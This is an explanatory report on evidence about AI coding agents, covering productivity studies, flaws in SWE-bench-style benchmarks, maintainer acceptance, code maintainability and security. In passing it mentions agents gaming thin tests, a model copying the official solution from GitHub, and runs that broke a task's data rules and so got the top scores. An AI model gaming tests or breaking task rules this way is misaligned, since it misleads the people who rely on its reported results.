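A more recent experiment compared two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because participants didn't choose their own tasks, they couldn't hold back the ones best suited to AI. The result covers a single task with an easily measured goal, and it shows the gain from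 a better model, not the total gain from using AI.

A forced change of model in June 2026 suggests a smaller effect on everyday output. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that they merged work at nearly the same rate as before. Adopting an agent made far more difference than the choice of model.

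The two results are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's experiment, so the drop in ability may have been smaller. The number of changes a team merges also depends on how much work it has and how fast it can review changes, so a developer who felt much slower during those weeks could have been coding much more slowly even though the team merged as much as before.

### How much weight an estimate can bear

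AI laboratories also rely on self-reported gains, including to judge how much AI is speeding up their own research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that its heaviest users estimated a median gain of two times and an average gain of more than three. According to METR, fewer than 20 people had answered the survey. In a thread reposted by the LessWrong user wunan, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected that the reported gains were inflated. He was concerned because scores on Anthropic's own tests of research ability were close to the maximum, which left little other evidence to rule out a rapid acceleration.

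Other evidence measures progress in AI models, not how fast individuals work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, as well as surveys. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

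Subtracting the error that METR found in 2025, about 40 percentage points, may not accurately correct a developer's estimate. The figure comes from 16 people using tools that were far less capable than today's, and METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with experimental results for the same developers and the same measure. The right correction for someone who runs several agents at once could be larger or smaller.

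A developer's report is more useful when it describes a particular job. Colleagues can check a claim like "The agent moved our tests to the new framework in an afternoon" against the project's history. If the team had put the job off for a year because it would have taken weeks, AI almost certainly saved time. "It makes me three times as fast" averages over hundreds of tasks, most of which the developer never did by hand. That claim is reasonable evidence that the developer finds the tool useful, but the number deserves little weight. The 19% slowdown is not a good reason to tell that developer they are wrong, though, because the agents, the tasks and the way people divide their attention have changed since METR measured it.

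## Why do benchmark scores and developers' experience disagree?

Coding agents now solve nearly all the tasks in some well-known benchmarks, yet programmers often say that much of the same agents' code isn't usable. Both can be true because a benchmark score usually measures how often an agent's code passes a fixed set of tests, while programmers also need code that fits their project and an agent that performs consistently from day to day.

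### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Many of these benchmarks follow the design of SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its tasks come from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in open-source Python projects. One task is based on an issue about a login function in the web framework Django that queries the database even when it receives no username.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how the benchmark grades an agent. The agent receives an issue and a copy of the project from before the developers fixed the issue, and writes a patch, or set of code changes. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything those tests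 cover. Nobody reads the agent's code, and it gets credit only if every test passes.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench and kept 500 that seemed fair, a set called SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks come from twelve projects, and nearly half are from Django. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the 500 tasks and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. A high score therefore shows that an agent is good at small, clearly described fixes in well-known Python projects.

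### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In March 2026 METR published a study that directly tested the complaint about unusable code. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. For the main comparison, they reviewed only patches that had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted the others as rejections.

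METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68 = 50%, because they accepted its patches half as often as the human ones. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

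On average, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores after the adjustment and 35 points below without it. The averages in the bottom row follow from these two gaps.

| Patches | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Average of five AI models | about 58% | about 23% | about 33% |

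METR reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, so the complaint was right about these models and projects. The size of the gap is less certain because the sample included only 47 human patches. Allowing for chance, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 54% to 80%, so a model with 34% acceptance could have an adjusted score of 43% to 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

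The maintainers rejected some patches for poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other patches broke another part of the project or failed to solve the issue, even though they had passed the tests. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed maintainer review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

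METR also estimated the longest task each model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes if it meant getting the maintainers' approval. These estimates are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### One attempt and no feedback

The agents in METR's study had only one attempt at each patch. A human contributor whose patch is too wordy can fix it after a reviewer comments, and an agent could often do the same. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on real projects in which maintainers merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half only after a person had revised them. This fits both the benchmark scores and the complaints,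 since the agent completes most of a task but a person often has to finish it.

The review conditions were also unusual. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, which might have made them more cautious. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already in their projects.

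The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. Maintainers' acceptance rates seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence was weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is larger or smaller for current models. METR suggests that the gap makes it a little less surprising that AI slowed developers down in its 2025 trial.

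### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

A test can also fail an agent unfairly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

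In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code so that the diagrams show type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

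In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems with one function in a single pull request. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed because of the other two.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' exact fix after a short hint about the Django login task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of other tasks word for word. Contamination can also help a model pass an unfair test. One task required a setting called `edit_only` that its description didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later version of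 Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the count at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

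Not every broken task rejects correct work. The model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, but only 531 remain after removing the 200 that the agents judged broken, so it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Some of these have thin tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Thin tests also allow test gaming. In other cases a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or, as Dan and colleagues discovered, copied the official solution from GitHub.

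When some of a benchmark's tasks reject correct solutions and others accept incorrect ones, its scores can look reasonable even though many of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose that 10 out of 100 tasks reject every solution and another 10 accept every solution. An agent that can solve 70% of each group loses 7 tasks and gains 3, so it scores 66 instead of 70. An agent that can solve 30% loses 3 and gains 7, so it scores 34 instead of 30. Each score is off by only 4 points, but the gap between the agents shrinks from 40 points to 32.

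The faults researchers find also depend on what they choose to examine. OpenAI first audited tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find tests that checked too little. In its main comparison, METR examined patches that had passed, so it could find only bad code that the tests had accepted. METR also ran a small check in which maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but METR hadn't chosen those issues at random, and the 138 tasks OpenAI audited were among the hardest. The tasks OpenAI found faulty make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

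That is still more than Brand and Denain's 2025 estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty. Epoch AI, the research group that published their report, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Average success and consistent success

An average score doesn't show whether an agent will succeed at the same task every time. For example, two agents could each pass 80% of their attempts on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so it would succeed four times in a row on only about 41% of them (0.8⁴). Programmers can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

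*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of the same question.

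These figures don't measure coding ability, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The researchers also based the questions on ones that at least one model had got wrong, so models probably do better on easy questions in general. But the same arithmetic applies to code. A programmer who gives an agent 20 small tasks a day, each with an independent 97% chance of success, will see at least one failure on 46% of days.

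A more direct measurement for coding agents comes from *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which ran seven models twice on each of 109 tasks reconstructed from recorded sessions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 63% of runs, but it succeeded both times on only 52% of tasks. It therefore succeeded once and failed once on about 22% of tasks, and failed twice on the remaining 26%. Two programmers who gave it the same task would have got different results more than a fifth of the time.

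If the agent had had the same 63% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in both runs on about 40% of them (0.63²). The actual figure was higher because some tasks were consistently easier for it than others. Experience with an agent can therefore help a programmer judge which jobs to give it, though two runs per task are too few to show which tasks it can reliably complete.

### Work that the benchmarks leave out

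Programmers also use agents for many jobs that these benchmarks don't include. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compares SWE-Bench Pro with 4,782 sessions from users of JetBrains' code editors. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks, but less than half of the users' messages in sessions with at least three messages. In the other messages, users asked the agent to, for example, explain code, plan a change, review work or run a command, and they often switched between these tasks within a session.

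Programmers ask coding assistants for different kinds of help, so no single benchmark can represent everyone. A programmer who mostly wants explanations may have a poor experience with an agent that scores very well at fixing bugs, or a good one with an agent that scores badly. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common request in SWE-chat was for help understanding existing code, but in the long JetBrains sessions, questions about how the project's code works made up only 6.1% of messages. The two studies sorted requests differently, but Slinko and colleagues also found clear differences between collections when they sorted them all by the same method.

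Users' requests are also shorter and less complete than benchmark tasks. The first message in a JetBrains session averaged about 31 words. To test whether this matters, Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into as many as three messages each and gave them to four models. The cost roughly doubled, but success rates didn't consistently rise or fall. In SWE-INTERACT, by contrast, the best agents' success fell by almost half when a simulated developer revealed the requirements gradually. One likely reason for the difference is that Slinko and colleagues kept every requirement and made each message clear enough to act on, while SWE-INTERACT's developer began with a vague request. If so, vague requests reduce success more than splitting a task across several messages does.

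### Benchmarks based on code review and real sessions

Several benchmarks from 2026 try to measure what users care about. One is FrontierCode, built by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their standards for merging code into grading criteria. A patch scores zero if it has a fault that would make the maintainer refuse to merge it. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check what the code does, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Each task's author also tried to get a deliberately bad solution past the criteria, and checked that the criteria didn't reject a valid but unusual one.

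In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, the lines of a warning would end up in different places. The maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the patch. In a real review, one comment would probably have got it fixed, so a score of zero is as harsh as allowing only a single attempt, as METR did.

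Scores on this benchmark are much lower than on SWE-bench. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the previous version, and its score fell because Cognition chose larger tasks and stricter criteria. Scores include partial credit, so 45.5% isn't the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Maintainers also disagree, as METR's 68% suggests, so one project's criteria may not predict another's decisions. The low scores do show that current agents often miss requirements that an experienced maintainer considers obvious. For example, they may fix a bug in one place and leave the same bug in similar code.

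SWE-Together takes its tasks from real sessions and uses a language model to simulate the user, who corrects the agent when it goes wrong. The benchmark measures both the final result and the number of corrections, with softer hints counted as a fifth of a correction. Claude Opus 4.8 needed 1.4 corrections per task on average, compared with 2.2 for MiniMax-2.7, the weakest model. In general, models that succeeded more often needed fewer corrections. When four people compared simulated sessions with real ones, they mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing.

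The success rates are again hard to interpret without a human baseline. The code from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the time, partly because the grading includes things a patch can't show, such as whether the agent explained its changes. The tasks also cover only part of real work. Wu and colleagues kept 109 of 11,260 sessions, fewer than 1%, because each task needed a public project, a clear goal and a checkable result. They excluded work that depended mainly on live services or private credentials, where agents have done some of their worst damage.

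According to Epoch AI, the company behind Cursor tests agents on ambiguous tasks from its users' sessions, including planning and code review. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) combines related sessions into one task, because developers often spread a single job over several conversations. It rewrites everything the developer asked for as one complete specification, so an agent that does well on these tasks may still struggle when a user reveals the same requirements over several days.

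## Does AI-written code make software harder to maintain and less secure?

Programmers often warn that AI-written code will cause trouble later. Their own experience is a weak guide to whether it does, because the trouble may take months to appear and often falls on someone other than the person who used the assistant. That person may never hear about it, and the colleague who has to fix the code may not know which lines an agent wrote. Even the maintainers in METR's study who rejected some AI-written patches for poor quality were only predicting how hard the code would be to maintain.

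The warnings are that AI-written code repeats existing code, is needlessly complex, takes more work to review, and has more security vulnerabilities. These problems can be measured across the whole project or per thousand lines of code. If a team writes twice as much code of the same quality, it will have about twice as many flaws in total but no more per line. The team then has more to maintain, even though the assistant's code is no worse.

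### An experiment on inherited code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested maintainability directly by having developers extend code that others had written. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professionals. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java recipe-search application, producing 39 solutions with AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended the search further without AI.

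| Measure in the second phase | Inherited AI-assisted code | Inherited code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' average rating of their own productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference in time ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the result is consistent with that code taking about a fifth longer to work on. The second phase had 75 developers rather than the 128 the researchers wanted, which left only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many of the times were the developers' own estimates, because about half of all participants took breaks. The experiment is good evidence against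 a very large slowdown in maintenance in this setting, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The researchers randomly assigned who inherited which code, but in the first phase they gave AI to people who preferred to work with it. This group included more Java beginners. A further analysis that adjusted for skill found that code from habitual AI users was slightly higher in quality, by 0.1 points.

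The first phase also suggests that the complaint that AI bloats a codebase may be true of only a few heavy users. The median developer with AI added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the median developer without it. But four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library.

The study covered only one small application and a single handover. The tools dated from late 2024, before coding agents were common, and the researchers didn't study security. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that produces the quality score, so he has an interest in the measure, although the main result did little to promote it.

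### Projects before and after they adopt an agent

Studies of real projects can follow code for longer. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. It identified them by the configuration files that Cursor users save in a project.

Young projects tend to become more complex whatever tools they use, so ordinary growth would look like an effect of Cursor in a simple before-and-after comparison. The researchers therefore found 1,380 similar projects without such files and compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. In a made-up example, if complexity rose by 50% in projects that adopted Cursor and by 10% in similar projects over the same months, the estimated effect of adoption would be 1.5 ÷ 1.1 − 1, or about 36%.

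In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Two measures of quality got worse and stayed worse. Warnings from static analysis, which scans code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%.

Both figures are totals for the whole project. In a second model that accounted for the growth of each codebase, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to 9%. Most of the decline seems to come from having more code, and a smaller part from code that is harder to follow. This still makes more work for whoever maintains the project, but it is a less serious criticism than saying that AI writes bad code.

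He and colleagues suggest that the added complexity later slowed the projects down. But they estimate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel out the gain in speed. They think many developers probably also lost enthusiasm and stopped using Cursor.

The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. The two groups did follow similar paths in the months before adoption, which supports this assumption but can't prove it. If a team adopts Cursor just as it starts an ambitious rewrite, the comparison will count the complexity added by the rewrite as an effect of Cursor. Some developers in the comparison group probably used Cursor or another assistant without leaving a trace, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Half of the adopting projects had three or fewer contributors, so the results may not apply to companies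 where every change goes through review.

A similar study of coding agents, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), found much the same. It separates projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent from those that already used an AI code editor.

| Change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |
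| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

Projects with an earlier AI editor became more complex without a clear increase in output, which is hard to explain by the volume of code alone. But the estimate for lines added is very imprecise and is compatible with an increase of a third.

How a team works may also matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that after projects adopted agents, complexity rose by 52.7% in those with the least developed AI configuration and by 26.7% in the rest. The configuration files may have limited the increase. But teams that write careful instructions for an agent probably also review its work more carefully, and experiments with rule files have found little effect on whether agents complete their tasks.

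### Duplicated code

The evidence that AI coding assistants increase duplication is weaker than the evidence that they increase complexity. He et al. estimate that the share of duplicated lines rose by 7% after projects adopted Cursor, though the increase could be due to chance. In the first phase of Borg et al., 9 of the 39 solutions written with AI introduced new duplication, compared with 4 of the 37 written without it, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

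The standard measure of duplicated code could also miss what programmers are complaining about. SonarQube, the tool that He and colleagues used, usually counts a block as duplicated only if at least ten statements or 100 tokens in a row match. If an agent overlooks an existing function and writes a second one that does the same thing with different code, the count would not rise, but the team would have two functions to keep consistent. The measure is also a percentage of all lines, so if a project grows by 50% and the percentage stays the same, the team has 50% more duplicated lines to maintain.

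Companies that sell code analytics also publish figures on code quality. He and colleagues cite a report from one such company, GitClear, whose title links Copilot to "downward pressure on code quality." These companies benefit when managers worry about their code, so their figures are better treated as a reason to study the question than as findings.

### Who does the extra work

Experienced developers often say that they can't review code as fast as AI lets others produce it. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this after the first release of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. Copilot officially supported only five programming languages at first, so they compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C++.

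For the same number of pull requests, projects in the supported languages needed 2.4% more follow-up changes before the code met their standards. The most active quarter of developers reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits.

The small rise in rework is plausible, but the claim in the title needs more support. The researchers estimate that each of the busiest developers reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews are unlikely to take as much time as 164 commits, so something else probably contributed. Regression to the mean could explain both changes in commits, because the researchers ranked people by their commits before Copilot's release. The published model doesn't clearly rule this out. The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot, which then only completed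 code.

Newer evidence supports a weaker version of the complaint. In Chen and Stratton's company records, reviews were longer after firms adopted agents. People also make almost nine in ten of the later commits that modify agents' code, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), so they still do most of the maintenance.

Some people argue that tidy code will matter less once agents maintain it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested this by giving agents cleaner and messier versions of the same code. Over 33 tasks, cleaner code didn't affect whether agents finished, but they left a smaller footprint when working on it. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had agents build on either agent-written or human-written code, and concludes that agents' code creates maintenance problems that compound as others extend it. Agents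 also seem to degrade their own code. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that code structure deteriorated in 77% of runs on SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents keep extending a program over many steps.

### Whether agents write secure code

A program can do everything its user asks and still let an attacker in, so a security test has to measure separately how often the code works and how often it is both working and secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this with six current models. The researchers removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked agents to write it again. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. The researchers then used hidden tests to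 check whether the code worked and to attack the running program.

The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but it both worked and resisted the attack on only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest on this combined measure. One task was to write a service that imports uploaded archives. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. The code failed all four security tests because it read the files with a method that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the same method.

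The researchers then repeated the tasks with four of the models and added one sentence that asked for secure code.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

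The reminder was an easy way to improve security for three of the models, but it still left most tasks insecure. It helped least where security depends on a policy that nobody had written down. Without the reminder, agents avoided about a third of the memory errors, which careful coding prevents. They almost never stopped a response from revealing data it should withhold (0.7%) or a server from contacting addresses it should refuse (2.4%).

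Every task comes from a place where a vulnerability is possible, and the researchers deliberately favored difficult tasks, so these rates don't mean that three quarters of agents' code is insecure. Most ordinary code gives an attacker much less to exploit. The benchmark also has no human baseline. People wrote the original code for most of the tasks, and that code always contained the vulnerability, so the results can't show that agents write less secure code than people. Wu's team includes members of the Qwen group, whose model wrote much of the test material, but that model ranked in the middle of those tested.

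An older benchmark, SusVibes, gave similar results. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced it with 186 feature requests from real projects, covering 79 types of security weakness. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that 57% of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Kraishan searched merged and proposed code in pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code. He found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times as long as those of the other groups.

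The two results are compatible because they concern different flaws. A scanner that searches for patterns can find a password in the code, but it can't detect that a permission check is missing, which is the kind of flaw agents handled worst in the benchmark. Agents may well avoid familiar mistakes more reliably than people do and still overlook how an attacker could misuse a working feature. A clean scan is good evidence that the code is free of those familiar mistakes, but very little evidence that it has the permission checks it needs.

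### Why the studies disagree

Kraishan also followed merged pull requests for 90 days to see whether they were reverted. Projects reverted 11.5% of people's pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. Code from each of the five agents needed no more follow-up commits per changed line than people's code did. These results look much better for agents than the rise in complexity that He and colleagues found, although the two studies overlap in time.

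| Study | Tools | How long the researchers followed the code | Outcome | Checks on the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Completion and chat tools, late 2024 | One further task | Time to change it, quality score | Had to pass tests |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, 2024 to 2025 | Several months | Warnings, complexity | Varied, and many projects were tiny |
| Xu and colleagues | Early Copilot, 2021 to 2022 | One year after release | Rework, reviews, commits | Review in Microsoft's projects |
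| Kraishan | Five agents, 2024 to 2025 | 90 days after merging | Reverts, later commits | Accepted by popular projects |

Review probably explains part of the difference. Kraishan followed only code that a popular project had agreed to merge, so review had already removed the worst of it. In a project with two contributors, nobody may review an agent's code. Timing also matters, because developers revert a broken feature within days, while tangled code can cause no trouble until someone needs to change it, perhaps long after the 90 days are over. The same project can therefore have low revert rates and rising complexity. The choice of tasks matters too, since people may give agents small, well-defined jobs that would seldom go wrong whoever did them.

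Studies of the same code can reach opposite conclusions. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that code from Devin can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on how researchers track and weight the lines and how long they observe them. Results also differ between projects. In one, developers later modified 17% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93% of the lines people had written themselves. In another, they modified 73% of the supervised agents' lines and 1% of people's, but that project had only 30 lines from supervised agents.

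## How can a practitioner's claim be tested?

A complaint such as "it forgets what we decided" is too vague to test, but a programmer can usually turn it into an experiment. The experiment may take a day or need thousands of runs, and the programmer can find out which with a short calculation before spending any money.

### From complaint to experiment

1. Name the kind of claim, since "it forgets what we decided" could be about existence, frequency, comparison, change or cause.
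2. Define the failure so that a script can detect it, or so that a reviewer can score it without knowing which tool or version did the work. "Ignores our conventions" is a matter of opinion, but a script can check whether each new function begins with a required comment.
3. Choose the comparison, such as another tool, an older version, or the same tool with one thing changed.
4. Keep everything else the same, including the versions of the model and the harness, the reasoning effort, the standing instructions and the starting files. Turn off automatic updates.
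5. Repeat each run, because the same agent can succeed and fail at the same task.
6. Before looking at any results, write down the number of runs, the outcome measure, and the reasons for excluding a run.
7. Publish the transcripts, prompts and scoring script, including the runs that went well.

Testers need to repeat their tests even if they turn off the model's randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at normal settings and ten times at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't make scores more stable. In one pair of runs at zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens. It then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let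 me check" in the other, looked in different places, and solved the task only in the second run.

Before a test begins, testers need to set the rules for excluding runs, because exclusions can change the result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each combination of agent and model 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding those ten lowered the best score from 0.83 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

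Choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results is just as risky. If an update changed nothing and a tester checks 20 unrelated symptoms, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing test results, corrects for every comparison the tester made, including any they might leave out of the report.

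### Which design suits which claim

| Claim | Design | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| "It can do this" | Repeat the reported steps on a clean copy of the project | 14 runs for a 96% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run in five |
| "It often does this" | Score a random sample of logged sessions | 400 sessions to measure a rate near 20% to within about 4 points |
| "Tool A does it more than tool B" | Give both tools the same tasks, several times | Nine runs of a 500-task benchmark per tool to detect a difference of 2 points |
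| "It got worse" | Run a fixed set of tasks before and after | As for two tools, with the first runs saved before the change |
| "This is what causes it" | Remove one component at a time | As for two tools, for every component |
| "It makes me faster" | Toss a coin for each task to decide whether to use AI | About 25 tasks to detect a doubling of speed, or 360 to detect a speed 1.2 times as high |

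A fault that doesn't reappear in a test may still be real, because the tester may have left out the condition that triggers it. OpenAI's engineers apparently did this with the Codex fault that occurred only with certain computer settings.

To measure how often a failure happens, the tester should sample from all sessions, including those nobody complained about. Some harnesses delete old logs, so a team that may want to count failures later should start saving its logs now.

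A tester comparing two tools should give both the same tasks, so that neither benefits from easier ones. If each tool attempts each task once, the tester can use McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results. The test uses only the tasks that one tool solves and the other doesn't. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, tool A alone solves 12 and tool B alone solves 4. If the tools were equally good, each of these 16 tasks would be equally likely to be solved by either tool, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. Tool A's lead of eight percentage points could therefore be luck.

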